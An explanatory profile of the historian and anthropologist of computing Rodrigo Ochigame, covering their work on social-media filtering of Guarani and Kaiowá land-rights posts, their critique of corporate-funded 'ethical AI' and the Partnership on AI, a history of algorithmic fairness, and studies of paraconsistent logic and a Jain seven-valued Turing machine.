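# Rodrigo Ochigame: career and scholarship, from MIT to Leiden University

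## Who is Rodrigo Ochigame, and what path led to Leiden?

Rodrigo Ochigame is a historian and anthropologist of computing and artificial intelligence, and an assistant professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands. They study formal models, which describe reasoning or a process in exact rules, and how people and circumstances shape the choice of those rules. Ochigame became known partly as a critic. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they worked for 14 months in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, and in December 2019 they published an essay in The Intercept accusing big technology companies of manipulating academia to avoid regulation. Their historical article "Informatics of the Oppressed", on alternative traditions of information science, won a 2020 research prize from the Association for Information Science and Technology, according to an older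 version of their Leiden staff page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–June 2014 | Fieldwork on social media and land disputes in Mato Grosso do Sul, Brazil |
| May–June 2016 | "Filtering Dissent", written with James Holston, appears in New Left Review |
| December 2019 | Essay on "ethical AI" in The Intercept, during the MIT doctorate |
| 2020 | "Informatics of the Oppressed" appears in Logic magazine |
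| 23 August 2021 | Presentation of the doctoral dissertation at MIT |
| 15 September 2021 | Submission of the dissertation |
| 3 March 2022 | Public lecture, the earliest dated trace of the Leiden post |
| 2024 | Article on automated mathematics in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society |
| 2025 | *Informática do oprimido*, a book in Portuguese, appears in São Paulo |

### From robotics to social science

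Ochigame grew up in Mato Grosso do Sul, a state in western Brazil near Bolivia and Paraguay. At 13, they saw other children playing with a robotics kit that Ochigame's school could not afford. They taught themselves programming and engineering, largely from MIT OpenCourseWare's free video lectures, built robots from cheaper parts, and won national recognition in Brazilian competitions, according to the August 2021 MIT News profile *Searching for multiplicity, in computer science and daily life*.

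Ochigame went to the University of California, Berkeley, to study computer science. Courses in the humanities and social sciences then led them to different questions. They told MIT News that computer scientists tend to regard their formal models as universal. Ochigame had come to see those models as products of particular cultures, economic conditions and historical accidents: "Algorithms encode the cultural assumptions of their designers." This claim is more convincing for a program that must decide what is important or interesting than for one that sorts numbers, which gives the same answer in Brazil as in California. Somebody has to define "important" and "interesting" before a computer can act on them. Ochigame's first substantial publication dealt with programs that make such decisions.

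### The case of "Filtering Dissent"

*Filtering Dissent* (Ochigame and Holston, 2016) examines how social media platforms choose what their users see, and how this affected an indigenous land movement in Ochigame's home state. Ochigame did the fieldwork there in May and June 2014.

Leiden's current publication list misprints the name of the co-author, the Berkeley anthropologist James Holston, as "J. Hoston". His full name appears on the article and in the entry in Leiden University's *Digitalisation Research Cluster*. The article also cites *Insurgent Citizenship*, a history of citizenship and land in Brazil, as the co-author's own book, and CITRIS's *James Holston*, a University of California profile, lists it among Holston's works. In 2011, Holston and Greg Niemeyer, a Berkeley colleague in art practice and new media, created a laboratory that builds apps for urban citizenship and direct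 democracy, according to UC San Diego's *Upcoming Event Monday March 10th* (2014).

The argument starts from the fact that a feed is an ordered list, so a platform needs some rule for selecting and ordering the items. Typically the software scores each item based on what users click, "like" or linger over, and puts the highest-scoring items near the top. Companies disclosed little about these rules, so Ochigame and Holston tested the platforms, compared the feeds of ordinary accounts with those of accounts they had created for the purpose, and read patents, corporate reports and research papers. They identified six "filtering logics": popularity, similarity between users, social ties, paid sponsorship, subscription and time. Facebook used all six, while Diaspora, a small nonprofit network, used only subscription and time.

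Similarity filtering is an example of what they meant by values written into code. The method uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with most cells empty. If two users have rated the same jazz artists highly, the program uses one user's ratings to fill a gap in the other's row. Researchers at MIT and at Xerox's PARC laboratory developed the method in the early 1990s to recommend songs, sort email and distribute technical reports. Advertisers, Amazon and Netflix then paid for much of its refinement, and judged success by sales and by predictions of taste in films. Social media companies later applied it to everything in the feed, including political speech, though nobody in this history set out to censor anyone.

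In Mato Grosso do Sul, about 45,000 Guarani and Kaiowá people were in conflict with agribusiness over land from which the Brazilian state had expelled them. Their assemblies, called Aty Guasu, published reports on Facebook, since the families and firms that owned farms also owned much of the local press and broadcasting. Ochigame and Holston traced how four of the logics worked against these reports:

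- Famasul, the state's agribusiness federation, paid Facebook to promote its posts. One of them, which described indigenous people as invaders, drew more likes and comments than the federation's next dozen unsponsored posts together.
- The Brazilian version of Facebook rendered "like" as *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". Aty Guasu posted videos of militia shootings and photographs of funerals, and most of these posts got no likes at all, so the popularity score pushed them down.
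- A map of 2,048 Facebook friends of a local solidarity group fell into two clusters, one mostly indigenous and one mostly not. A filter that favours close ties passes little from one cluster to the other.
- People who did see news of the disputes saw articles that all leaned the same way. Many who had seen only the agribusiness side were willing to consider the other when somebody showed it to them.

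They also counted likes and shares for the Facebook pages of seven parties to the disputes, as of April 2015. The last column below divides the likes per post by the size of each page's following, a calculation that does not appear in the article.

| Page | Page likes | Likes per post | Shares per post | Likes per post, per 1,000 page likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aty Guasu (indigenous assemblies) | 5,154 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
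| Conselho Indigenista Missionário (Catholic missionaries) | 20,278 | 19.6 | 24.5 | 0.97 |
| Famasul (agribusiness) | 49,194 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| Instituto Socioambiental (Brazilian NGO) | 69,128 | 113.4 | 116.4 | 1.64 |
| Survival International (NGO) | 147,957 | 229.4 | 156.3 | 1.55 |
| Movimento dos Trabalhadores Sem Terra (land reform) | 178,213 | 176.1 | 123.6 | 0.99 |
| Correio do Estado (local newspaper) | 343,352 | 141.9 | 35.5 | 0.41 |

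Aty Guasu comes last on every raw measure, the result that Ochigame and Holston stress. But relative to its following, it got about as many likes as Famasul and more shares. Most of the gap between the two comes from the size of their audiences, and the figures cannot show how much of that difference Facebook's ranking itself produced, since a page that the feed hides also gains followers slowly. The missionaries and large NGOs, who also spoke for land rights, got far more response per post than Famasul, so agribusiness did not outdo the indigenous cause as a whole. The numbers support the narrower conclusion that the Guarani and Kaiowá mostly did not find an audience on Facebook when speaking for themselves, although organizations speaking on their behalf did.

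Three Facebook employees had offered a rival explanation in the journal Science in 2015, reporting that users' own choices narrowed their political exposure more than the company's algorithm did. Ochigame and Holston objected that the sample contained only users who had declared a political orientation, and that the comparison left out the biggest filter, Facebook's policy of showing people what their friends had shared. The disagreement is mainly about whether to attribute that policy's effects to users or to Facebook. Users choose their friends, but Facebook

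 chose to make friendship govern how news circulates. The objection seems right on that point, though it doesn't settle how large the remaining effect of ranking is.

The best evidence that the feed mattered comes from when activists got around it. In October 2012 a federal court ordered the eviction of a Guarani and Kaiowá community, and Aty Guasu published an open letter in protest. Sympathizers began changing their surnames on Facebook to "Guarani-Kaiowá". A surname appears beside every comment and message, however posts are ranked, and puzzled friends asked about it or looked it up. Google searches for the two words rose sharply, and activists organized demonstrations in more than fifty cities. Then Facebook banned the surname under its real-names policy, even for Guarani and Kaiowá users. Attendance at the solidarity group's meetings fell from around eighty in November 2012 to three.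 The feed's effect is hard to isolate, because the court ruling and a wave of sensational headlines about "collective suicide" came at the same time, and public attention usually fades anyway.

Ochigame and Holston therefore distinguished between being able to speak and being heard. Anyone with an internet connection could open an account and speak, but that didn't guarantee an audience, so they considered free speech necessary but not enough. They called for a "politics of audibility", a public argument over the rules that determine whose words reach whom. They proposed laws to make platforms publish their algorithms, tricks like the surname campaign, and new platforms whose users could set the filters themselves. They conceded that the tricks work only briefly, and that publishing an algorithm would inform users without changing what it promotes or buries. Ochigame later designed experimental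 search engines as alternatives, including Search Atlas, with the computer scientist Katherine Ye.

### Training at MIT

Ochigame chose MIT's doctoral program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology and Society (HASTS), which dates from 1988. Its home field, science and technology studies, examines how social, political and economic conditions shape scientific knowledge and technology. Students take at least ten subjects, normally starting with seminars in social theory, historical method and science and technology studies, and must master the underlying concepts of the science or engineering they write about, according to MIT's *Science, Technology, and Society*. In the third year they take three seven-hour written exams and a two-hour oral exam, according to MIT's guide to the general examination. They then research and write a dissertation.

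HASTS treats computational methods as an object of study rather than as tools for analysing society. Its own methods are archival research and ethnography, as a student who entered in 2016 explains in *Advice for potential HASTS applicants*, by crystaljjlee. Ethnography means spending long periods among the people one studies, observing and talking with them. An anthropologist of computing may read a logician's papers in an archive, then observe engineers in a laboratory as they argue over a design. Ochigame's work included reading hundreds of books in anthropology, history, philosophy and computer science, and travelling to archives and to interviews with mathematicians, scientists and engineers. Ochigame also regularly attended randomly chosen MIT seminars, on subjects from astrophysics to macroeconomics, MIT News reported.

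Ochigame held the Media Lab job during these years and also did a good deal of teaching. They were a teaching assistant for The Meaning of Life, an anthropology course in which students questioned their assumptions about family, sex and money. With Marion Boulicault, Dheekshita Kumar and Serena Booth, they also helped design the material on ethical and social issues for 6.036, MIT's introductory machine-learning course. MIT News reported in 2022 that the team worked with the instructor Leslie Kaelbling and the teaching assistants to add questions about biased data, biased models and fairness to the weekly labs. Students worked on these questions in the same session as the technical exercise, and had to discuss their work with an instructor before they could check it off. The course is now called 6.390. In spring 2026, MIT OpenCourseWare, where Ochigame had learned to program as a teenager,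 published a version of the labs, *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning (Formerly 6.036)*, by Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues (2026). Ochigame is one of its six authors.

Ochigame told MIT News in 2021 that they could not have asked for a better place intellectually than MIT, but they were also politically critical of it. Moving between departments had shown them how funders shape research agendas, and they worried that MIT's dependence on military and corporate sponsorship restricted the questions its researchers ask.

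They presented their dissertation, *Remodeling Rationality* (2021), a study of unorthodox models of logic and computation, on 23 August 2021. Gardner (2021), in *Reminder*, a notice to the program's mailing list, named the four members of the committee:

- Stefan Helmreich, professor of anthropology at MIT, who chaired the committee and was Ochigame's adviser
- Eden Medina, associate professor of science, technology, and society at MIT
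- Sally Haslanger, professor of philosophy and of women's and gender studies at MIT
- Lucy Suchman, professor emerita of sociology at Lancaster University in England

A philosopher is a less obvious choice than the other three for a dissertation in history and anthropology, but Ochigame was writing about systems of logic and what people count as rational, both of which philosophers study.

### The post at Leiden

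Ochigame most likely took up the post at Leiden University, in the Netherlands, between late August 2021 and 3 March 2022. Leiden's staff page gives no start date. The earliest dated evidence is *Rodrigo Ochigame*, a notice from Rietveld Sandberg Research, part of a Dutch art academy, for a public lecture on 3 March 2022, which describes Ochigame as an assistant professor at Leiden.

Ochigame works in Leiden's Institute of Cultural Anthropology and Development Sociology, where they belong to a research group on digitalization. They teach classical and contemporary social theory, ethnographic and historical research methods, and the ethnographic and historical study of science and technology, according to the current version of Leiden University's *Rodrigo Ochigame*. They are also a board member of the Dutch Anthropological Association and belong to the advisory board of a Duke University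 Press journal, Critical AI. They are turning their dissertation into a first book, and a Veni grant from the Dutch Research Council supports a second project, on computational modelling in the sciences.

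## What did Ochigame do at the MIT Media Lab, and what did they conclude about AI ethics?

Ochigame spent 14 months at the MIT Media Lab as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the lab's director. They stopped working there on 15 August 2019, immediately after Ito published a first apology for his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier whom prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking of underage girls. Ito admitted taking Epstein's money for the lab and his own venture funds, and later resigned from his posts at MIT.

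On 20 December 2019 Ochigame published an account of those months, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, in The Intercept. They had concluded that talk of "ethical AI" served a campaign by technology companies to avoid legal limits on their products, and that universities, including MIT, had lent the campaign credibility.

### Ito's group and its money

Ito financed many projects through the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, based at the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Its founders wanted to apply the humanities and social sciences to AI, according to the Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, and eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar gave $10 million each, GeekWire reported. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett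 Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. So two technology investors supplied about three quarters of the money, though no technology company was among these donors. The two host institutions received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million in grants, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*.

Criminal justice was one of the fund's first subjects, and the lab's researchers concentrated on pretrial risk assessment. In this practice, software compares an accused person with past defendants and scores how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges can use the score when deciding who waits for trial in jail. In *Interventions Over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and colleagues, including Ito, warned that people might mistake such scores for a neutral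 cure for judges' bias. Ochigame co-wrote "Beyond Legitimation", a 2018 workshop paper on fairness, interpretability and accuracy in machine learning, with Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Madars Virza.

A basic problem is that police records show arrests, not crimes. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods break the law equally often, but police patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A program trained on those records will rate that neighbourhood's residents as riskier, and its predictions will come true as long as the heavy patrols continue. Better statistics won't fix this, because the program already predicts arrests correctly.

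In 2019 Ito and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain invited Ochigame to their course to debate Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago's business school. Mullainathan and his co-authors argued that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove, because a manager can invent reasons after the fact, but an investigator can change one input to a program and see whether the result changes. Ochigame's draft paper, "The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness", argued that no mathematical property could define fairness apart from its social setting. The two positions are partly compatible. Rerunning a program can show that it treats women differently, but not whether courts should jail people based on predicted arrests. Ito wrote in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the answer to that question determines whether to improve the predictions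 or to question the whole system of incarceration.

### The case against "ethical AI"

Ochigame's essay distinguishes three ways of regulating a technology:

- **No legal regulation:** companies follow ethical principles if they choose to.
- **Moderate regulation:** the law encourages or requires technical adjustments that don't seriously threaten profits.
- **Restrictive regulation:** the law limits or bans use of the technology.

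Ochigame argued that the technology industry accepts voluntary principles and moderate regulation but opposes restrictions, and that "ethical AI" gave it a respectable way to express that position. Ochigame's example was facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, notably in Washington state, that would require measures such as tests for bias. A more accurate system would solve the problem of police facial recognition misidentifying Black people, but it would make mass surveillance worse. Ochigame added that large firms may prefer a mild law to none, since they can pay for the specialists needed to comply more easily than smaller firms can.

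This explains what companies want, but the essay also claims that they got universities to help them. Some of the evidence comes from an interview with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. She was lead author of the 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness, which defines fairness as a mathematical property of algorithms. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. But Microsoft managers had encouraged the research because the firm was developing a new advertising system and wanted a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believed that Dwork's intentions were honest, and Microsoft declined to comment. The episode shows a company promoting fairness research for regulatory reasons, but Dwork worked for Microsoft at the time, so it is evidence about a corporate laboratory rather than a university.

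Ochigame made a related charge against the Pentagon. In November 2019 its innovation board, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended ethical principles for military AI. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the military wants an unfair advantage in a fight. Ochigame objected that this version of ethics excluded any consideration of banning drones for targeted killing.

### The Partnership on AI and S.B. 10

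The essay's main case is the Partnership on AI, a membership body that Microsoft, Google/DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Academic and nonprofit organizations could join, and the Media Lab did.

In August 2018 California enacted S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Under cash bail, people who cannot pay may stay in jail until trial. The state's Judicial Council would have to address bias in the risk assessment tools. In November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. Ochigame called this an attempt to influence legislation, and the staff did write of a chance to "impact this legislation". But the bill was already law, so by then the staff could mainly influence how the courts carried it out.

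Ochigame and three lab colleagues, whom the essay does not name, objected in December. They opposed the tools outright, whereas the draft treated problems such as bias as fixable with better data and procedures. One colleague warned Ito by email that this would "validate" risk assessment. Another complained that nonprofit members gave the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. A coalition against jail expansion, which included Black Lives Matter, also rejected the tools. Ochigame disclosed that they had volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition.

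The four urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ochigame wanted a public statement and a rival alliance, and a colleague suggested giving the money to groups doing more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito agreed with the complaint, at least in private. He wrote to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, about the Partnership: "They water down stuff we try to say." In January 2019, Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership, with Ochigame and colleagues present. According to Ochigame, both men said the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they had started with better intentions.

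The lab stayed in the Partnership anyway. Ochigame explained this by saying that Ito needed the people he criticized, such as Siegel, whom he described as a "potential funder". Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment. The emails are hard to dismiss because Ito was disparaging a body his own lab belonged to. However, one participant in the dispute selected them, and readers see only excerpts.

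The Partnership's final report, published on 26 April 2019, was tougher than the essay suggests. Between 30 and 40 member organizations contributed text or suggestions, according to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The report set ten minimum requirements for using risk assessment tools. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called existing tools "not suitable" for deciding whether to detain people, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Law Enforcement Tools Could Be Inaccurate*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology justice group, knew of no US jurisdiction close to meeting all ten requirements, according to Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions*. Ochigame listed the topics the requirements covered but left out these harsh verdicts. They quoted a milder passage, about experts who thought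 courts should never detain anyone on a score alone without an individual hearing, and dismissed it as a "meek concession".

But a list of requirements also implies that a tool meeting them would be acceptable. Four days after publication, Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of pretrial risk assessment, welcomed the report in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It agreed with the report's principles and praised "validated, evidence-based" risk assessments. Ochigame's colleagues had predicted roughly this effect.

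It is less clear whether the companies gained anything. None of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, which Ochigame gave as the reason they conceded easily. That also makes S.B. 10 a weaker example of companies protecting their products. Their interest was at most indirect, since lawmakers who came to see risk scores as fixable might see facial recognition, a much larger market, the same way.

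Academics as well as industry supported the tools. In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) defended them as a way to end mass pretrial jailing. They wrote that US jails held at least half a million people awaiting trial, many of whom were simply too poor to pay bail. Media Lab researchers could also disagree in public. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle announced on the lab's website, in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, that 27 researchers had signed a statement of concern about using risk scores to reduce jail populations.

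S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold, and in November 2020 voters rejected it by 56.4 to 43.6 percent. The industry spent $10 million against the law, while supporters raised $13.6 million, according to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020). KQED reported in *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* that progressives were split and that many groups wanted to end cash bail but feared the new system would jail more people. Opponents of the algorithm won alongside the bail companies, and cash bail survived. In March 2021 the state's supreme court severely restricted the use of cash bail against people who cannot afford it.

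### Does industry money steer the research?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made the same charge eight months earlier, accusing companies of "ethics washing" in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Ochigame added inside evidence from one laboratory, and disclosed that Omidyar, a donor to the fund their essay criticized, also funded The Intercept.

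In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how much of computer science faculty had received funding from technology companies. They searched the websites and published CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, then widened the search to include graduate funding and past jobs. "AI ethics" below refers to professors who published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages leave out professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine.

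| Professors | Grants or awards from Big Tech | Any financial tie to Big Tech |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The comparison with AI researchers in general matters more than the last figure, 97 percent. Professors who wrote about ethics received grants and awards at the same rate as other AI researchers, and the difference in the last column is about three people. The numbers therefore show that industry money was common throughout AI at four elite universities, but they don't show that companies singled out ethics.

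A "tie" could also be slight. Mohamed Abdalla's own internship at Google would count as one, yet he compared the industry with tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, and they said they could not prove intent. They argued that money can shape research without intent, as scholars adjust their questions to suit likely funders. They cited Ochigame's essay for the Partnership's conduct, so their paper is not independent support on that point.

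Sponsors seem more likely to have influenced which questions researchers asked than what answers they reached. Ito's fund and technology companies helped sponsor the 2018 Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency conference. One observer noticed that few of its papers criticized large companies directly and that many dealt instead with software used by city governments, according to DATACTIVE's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (2018). Yet one of the papers, by Barabas and colleagues, questioned the assumptions behind fairness research itself.

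Ochigame acknowledged that some AI ethics research was "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, reprinted the essay and added another cause. Governments had cut support for universities, so researchers needed outside money, and AI ethics was easy to fund. On this account, companies need not manipulate anyone, because scholars approach them for funding. The editors included themselves, since their book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars.

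### Four centuries of fair algorithms

In January 2020 Ochigame followed the Intercept essay with a historical one, *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*. It traces attempts to settle disputes about fairness by calculation back to the 1620s, when English mathematicians published tables for setting fair terms for leases of farmland, especially the Church's. The tables gave the "present value" of future property. At an interest rate r, a sum due in n years is worth that sum divided by (1 + r)ⁿ today. At 5 percent, £100 due in ten years is worth £61 now; at 10 percent, it is worth £39. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the choice of rate favours one side. In 1706 the English used such a calculation to set the £398,085 and 10 shillings they would pay Scottish stakeholders for higher future taxes under the planned union.

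Probability theory also grew out of questions of fairness. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes when players abandon a game of chance. If the first to win three rounds takes everything and play stops at two to one, the leader has an even chance of winning the next round. Losing it would tie the score and entitle each player to half the stakes, so the leader's fair share is ½ + ½ × ½, or three quarters. Eighteenth-century mathematicians extended such reasoning to witnesses and courts. By the mid-nineteenth century critics had largely discredited this use of probability, partly because they no longer believed that moral judgment worked like a calculation.

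In 1881 American life insurers revived the idea in a harsher form when they began charging Black customers more, citing average death rates. Julius Chappelle, a Black legislator in Massachusetts, proposed a ban in 1884. He and his allies shifted the debate from past deaths to what Black Americans could achieve in the future, and the ban passed.

In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers again. The industry replied with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, and by the early 1980s it had defeated federal legislation for unisex insurance. Activists lost because they kept arguing about the accuracy of particular statistics, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*. Chappelle had won by refusing to do so. The credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac & Company likewise used claims of statistical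 objectivity in the 1970s to avoid a law that would have banned its scorecards. This was an early parallel to the lobbying Ochigame described in The Intercept.

Actuarial fairness meant accurate prediction. Today's researchers usually treat fairness as a separate goal, which may conflict with accuracy or with another definition of fairness. Imagine a score that labels people "high risk" or "low risk", where 60 percent of the high-risk people and 20 percent of the low-risk people are later arrested, whatever their race. The score then means the same thing for everyone. But suppose that police later arrest 50 people in one group of 100 and 30 in another:

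| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk people not arrested later | 30 | 10 |
| All people not arrested later | 50 | 70 |
| Share of them wrongly labelled high risk | 60% | 14% |

In Ochigame's view, the debate over which of these measures should be equal leaves out whether courts should jail people on the basis of a score at all. They concluded that algorithmic fairness is an old aspiration that keeps returning, and that the people affected organize against the official definition each time. The second claim is too sweeping. The essay describes no resistance to the church leases or to Pascal's division of the stakes, and the payment of 1706 helped settle a political conflict. The claim fits risk classification much better, where a company or court scores people who never agreed to the method.

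In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) cites Ochigame's history only once, to show how old the idea is, but he reaches a similar conclusion about the field. He asks whether a risk score with no racial disparity would make it just to jail people for crimes they might commit. He also writes that sellers of hiring software advertise their bias audits, though he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product can predict job performance. One such program rated the same video of an applicant much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

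Narayanan agrees that companies co-opted the fairness movement and watered it down. But he credits its rise to civil rights groups, academics and journalists, and gives five other reasons for its focus on discrimination. For example, mathematicians found the problem tractable, and lawyers could apply existing law. This account of the field's origins is more convincing than Ochigame's "field conjured by a corporate lobby", and it allows for real successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener biased against women. Ochigame's larger fear was that small repairs would protect harmful systems from restriction. Narayanan notes that many scholars share this fear, but that it is hard to test.

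## What does Ochigame mean by unorthodox models of computing?

The unorthodox models of computing Ochigame has in mind change something that most computer scientists take for granted, such as the rule that a statement and its denial can't both be true. In the abstract of their 2021 dissertation, *Remodeling Rationality*, Ochigame argues that computing doesn't have to rest on the formal models it uses now, and that computational rationality "is open to radically distinct alternatives".

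Part I of the dissertation covers the history of Brazilian systems of nonclassical logic, an Indian idea for nonbinary Turing machines (which would use more than two values), and the information science that developed in Cuba after the revolution. Part II is about current AI, especially attempts to put ethics and aesthetics into the mathematics of optimization, in which a program looks for the choice that scores highest on some measure. Part III presents experimental methods for indexing and searching information.

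Alternatives to the standard models clearly exist, because people have devised them. Ochigame also told MIT News that even mathematical logic and Turing machines encode particular cultural assumptions. This claim is bolder, and the historical cases support it unevenly.

Ochigame is turning the dissertation into a book with the same title but a different scope. In 2022 Rietveld Sandberg Research still described Ochigame's research with the examples of Brazil, India and Cuba. Leiden University now describes the book as a global history of unorthodox models during the Cold War, with nonclassical logics, nonbinary Turing machines and unconventional artificial neural networks as examples. Neural networks are new to the list, and the description doesn't mention Cuba, AI ethics or search engines. These are only examples, so the book may still have a chapter on Cuba, but Ochigame has meanwhile published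 on Cuba separately.

### A logic that survives contradiction

Newton da Costa, a mathematician in Curitiba, set out the best-known Brazilian nonclassical logic in a 1963 thesis on inconsistent formal systems. Around 1900, mathematicians had found that the most natural rules for forming sets lead to contradictions, and most responded by restricting the rules. Da Costa wanted to know whether one could leave a contradiction in a theory and still reason usefully with the rest. Ochigame drew on da Costa's work in a talk at the Jain Family Institute, a research organization in New York.

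Standard logic doesn't allow this, because a single contradiction proves everything. Suppose a hospital database holds two conflicting records about a patient called Ana. One says that she is allergic to penicillin (A), and the other says that she is not (not-A). Let B be any unrelated statement, for instance that the hospital has no roof. A program that applies standard logic to the records can reason as follows:

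1. The first record says A.
2. If A is true, then "A or B" is true, whatever B happens to be.
3. The second record says not-A, which rules out the first half of "A or B".
4. So B must be true, and the hospital has no roof.

The same steps would prove that the hospital does have a roof. Logicians call this "explosion", and a logic that prevents it "paraconsistent". Da Costa prevented it by changing the meaning of "not". In standard logic, exactly one of A and not-A is true. In C₁, the first of da Costa's systems, at least one of them must be true, but both may be. "Or" works as before. That permits the following assignment of values:

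| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| A (Ana is allergic) | true |
| not-A (Ana is not allergic) | true |
| A or B | true, because A is |
| B (the hospital has no roof) | false |

A valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Here "A or B" and not-A are both true while B is false, so the final step is invalid in C₁, although step 2 is still valid.

Rejecting the rule is a drawback, since people use it all the time. If Bruno takes either aspirin or ibuprofen, and he doesn't take aspirin, a doctor concludes that he takes ibuprofen. Da Costa therefore allowed the rule for statements that behave consistently. He wrote A° as shorthand for "not (A and not-A)", and anyone who adds this to the premises can use the rule on A again. The program can then reason normally about Bruno while limiting the effects of the contradiction in Ana's records. But the logic can't determine which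 of Ana's records is right, and someone must still decide which statements to treat as consistent. Ordinary databases mostly avoid explosion more crudely, by looking up stored records without trying to deduce everything that follows from them.

Da Costa's system shows that logicians could drop a rule that had seemed indispensable and still have a working logic. It is weaker evidence that logic reflects local culture, because people in very different places found the same shortcoming in the standard rules. Stanisław Jaśkowski had published a logic that also tolerated contradictions in Poland in 1948, and logicians in the United States and Australia later built others.

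### A seven-valued machine in Kolkata

Local tradition matters more in the Indian case, which *Decolonizing the Turing Machine* (Ochigame, 2022) places at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata during the 1950s. After independence from Britain, the institute's director, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, and his staff were trying to import or manufacture India's first digital computers. Together, Mahalanobis and J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist who left England and later became an Indian citizen, also tried to rethink the theory of computation using Jain philosophy.

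Sanskrit texts of the Jain tradition describe seven ways of asserting something. The first three are that a thing is, in some respect, so, not so, or inexpressible, and the other four combine these. In a 1957 article, Haldane used an experiment on perception to explain the scheme. An experimenter shows someone a very faint light several times and asks each time whether it is on. The person may answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and may answer differently on different occasions. A record of which answers occurred has seven possible forms: three with a single answer, three with two different answers and one with all three. A record that allowed only "yes" or "no" could not distinguish a person who is always uncertain from one who keeps changing their mind.

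A Turing machine is the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads a symbol on a tape, writes a symbol and moves one step, following a finite table of rules. According to Ochigame, Mahalanobis and Haldane imagined a version that replaced binary logic with the sevenfold Jain system. Ochigame stresses how ambitious this was, since they were questioning the basic model of computing as well as choosing which machines to buy. But in Ochigame's account they did not build the machine, and Ochigame writes of "failures" as well as accomplishments.

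There is also a mathematical objection. Turing's definition allows any finite set of symbols, not only binary ones. Three binary digits have eight combinations, enough to represent the seven Jain values, so an ordinary computer can store them and follow a table of rules for combining them. As long as those rules are finite and definite, the seven-valued machine can't compute anything that a binary one can't. The same goes for da Costa's logic, which an ordinary program can check. Even the table above uses only "true" and "false". Nor does a model's place of origin make its results less valid. Turing's proof that some problems have no general computing procedure is as valid in Kolkata as in Cambridge, where he worked.

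Ochigame takes up neither point in the abstracts of the dissertation and the Kolkata paper. Ochigame comes closest to an answer in the interview with MIT News, where they said it was tempting to call one model of the world correct and the others not, but that one could instead "appreciate the variety" of ways of making sense of it. That describes an attitude, but leaves open what to do when two models give different answers and whether anything is wrong with the standard one. In the talk at the Jain Family Institute, while criticizing algorithmic fairness, Ochigame said their hopes were "not for a new model", so they don't seem to want a Jain or Brazilian standard to replace the current one.

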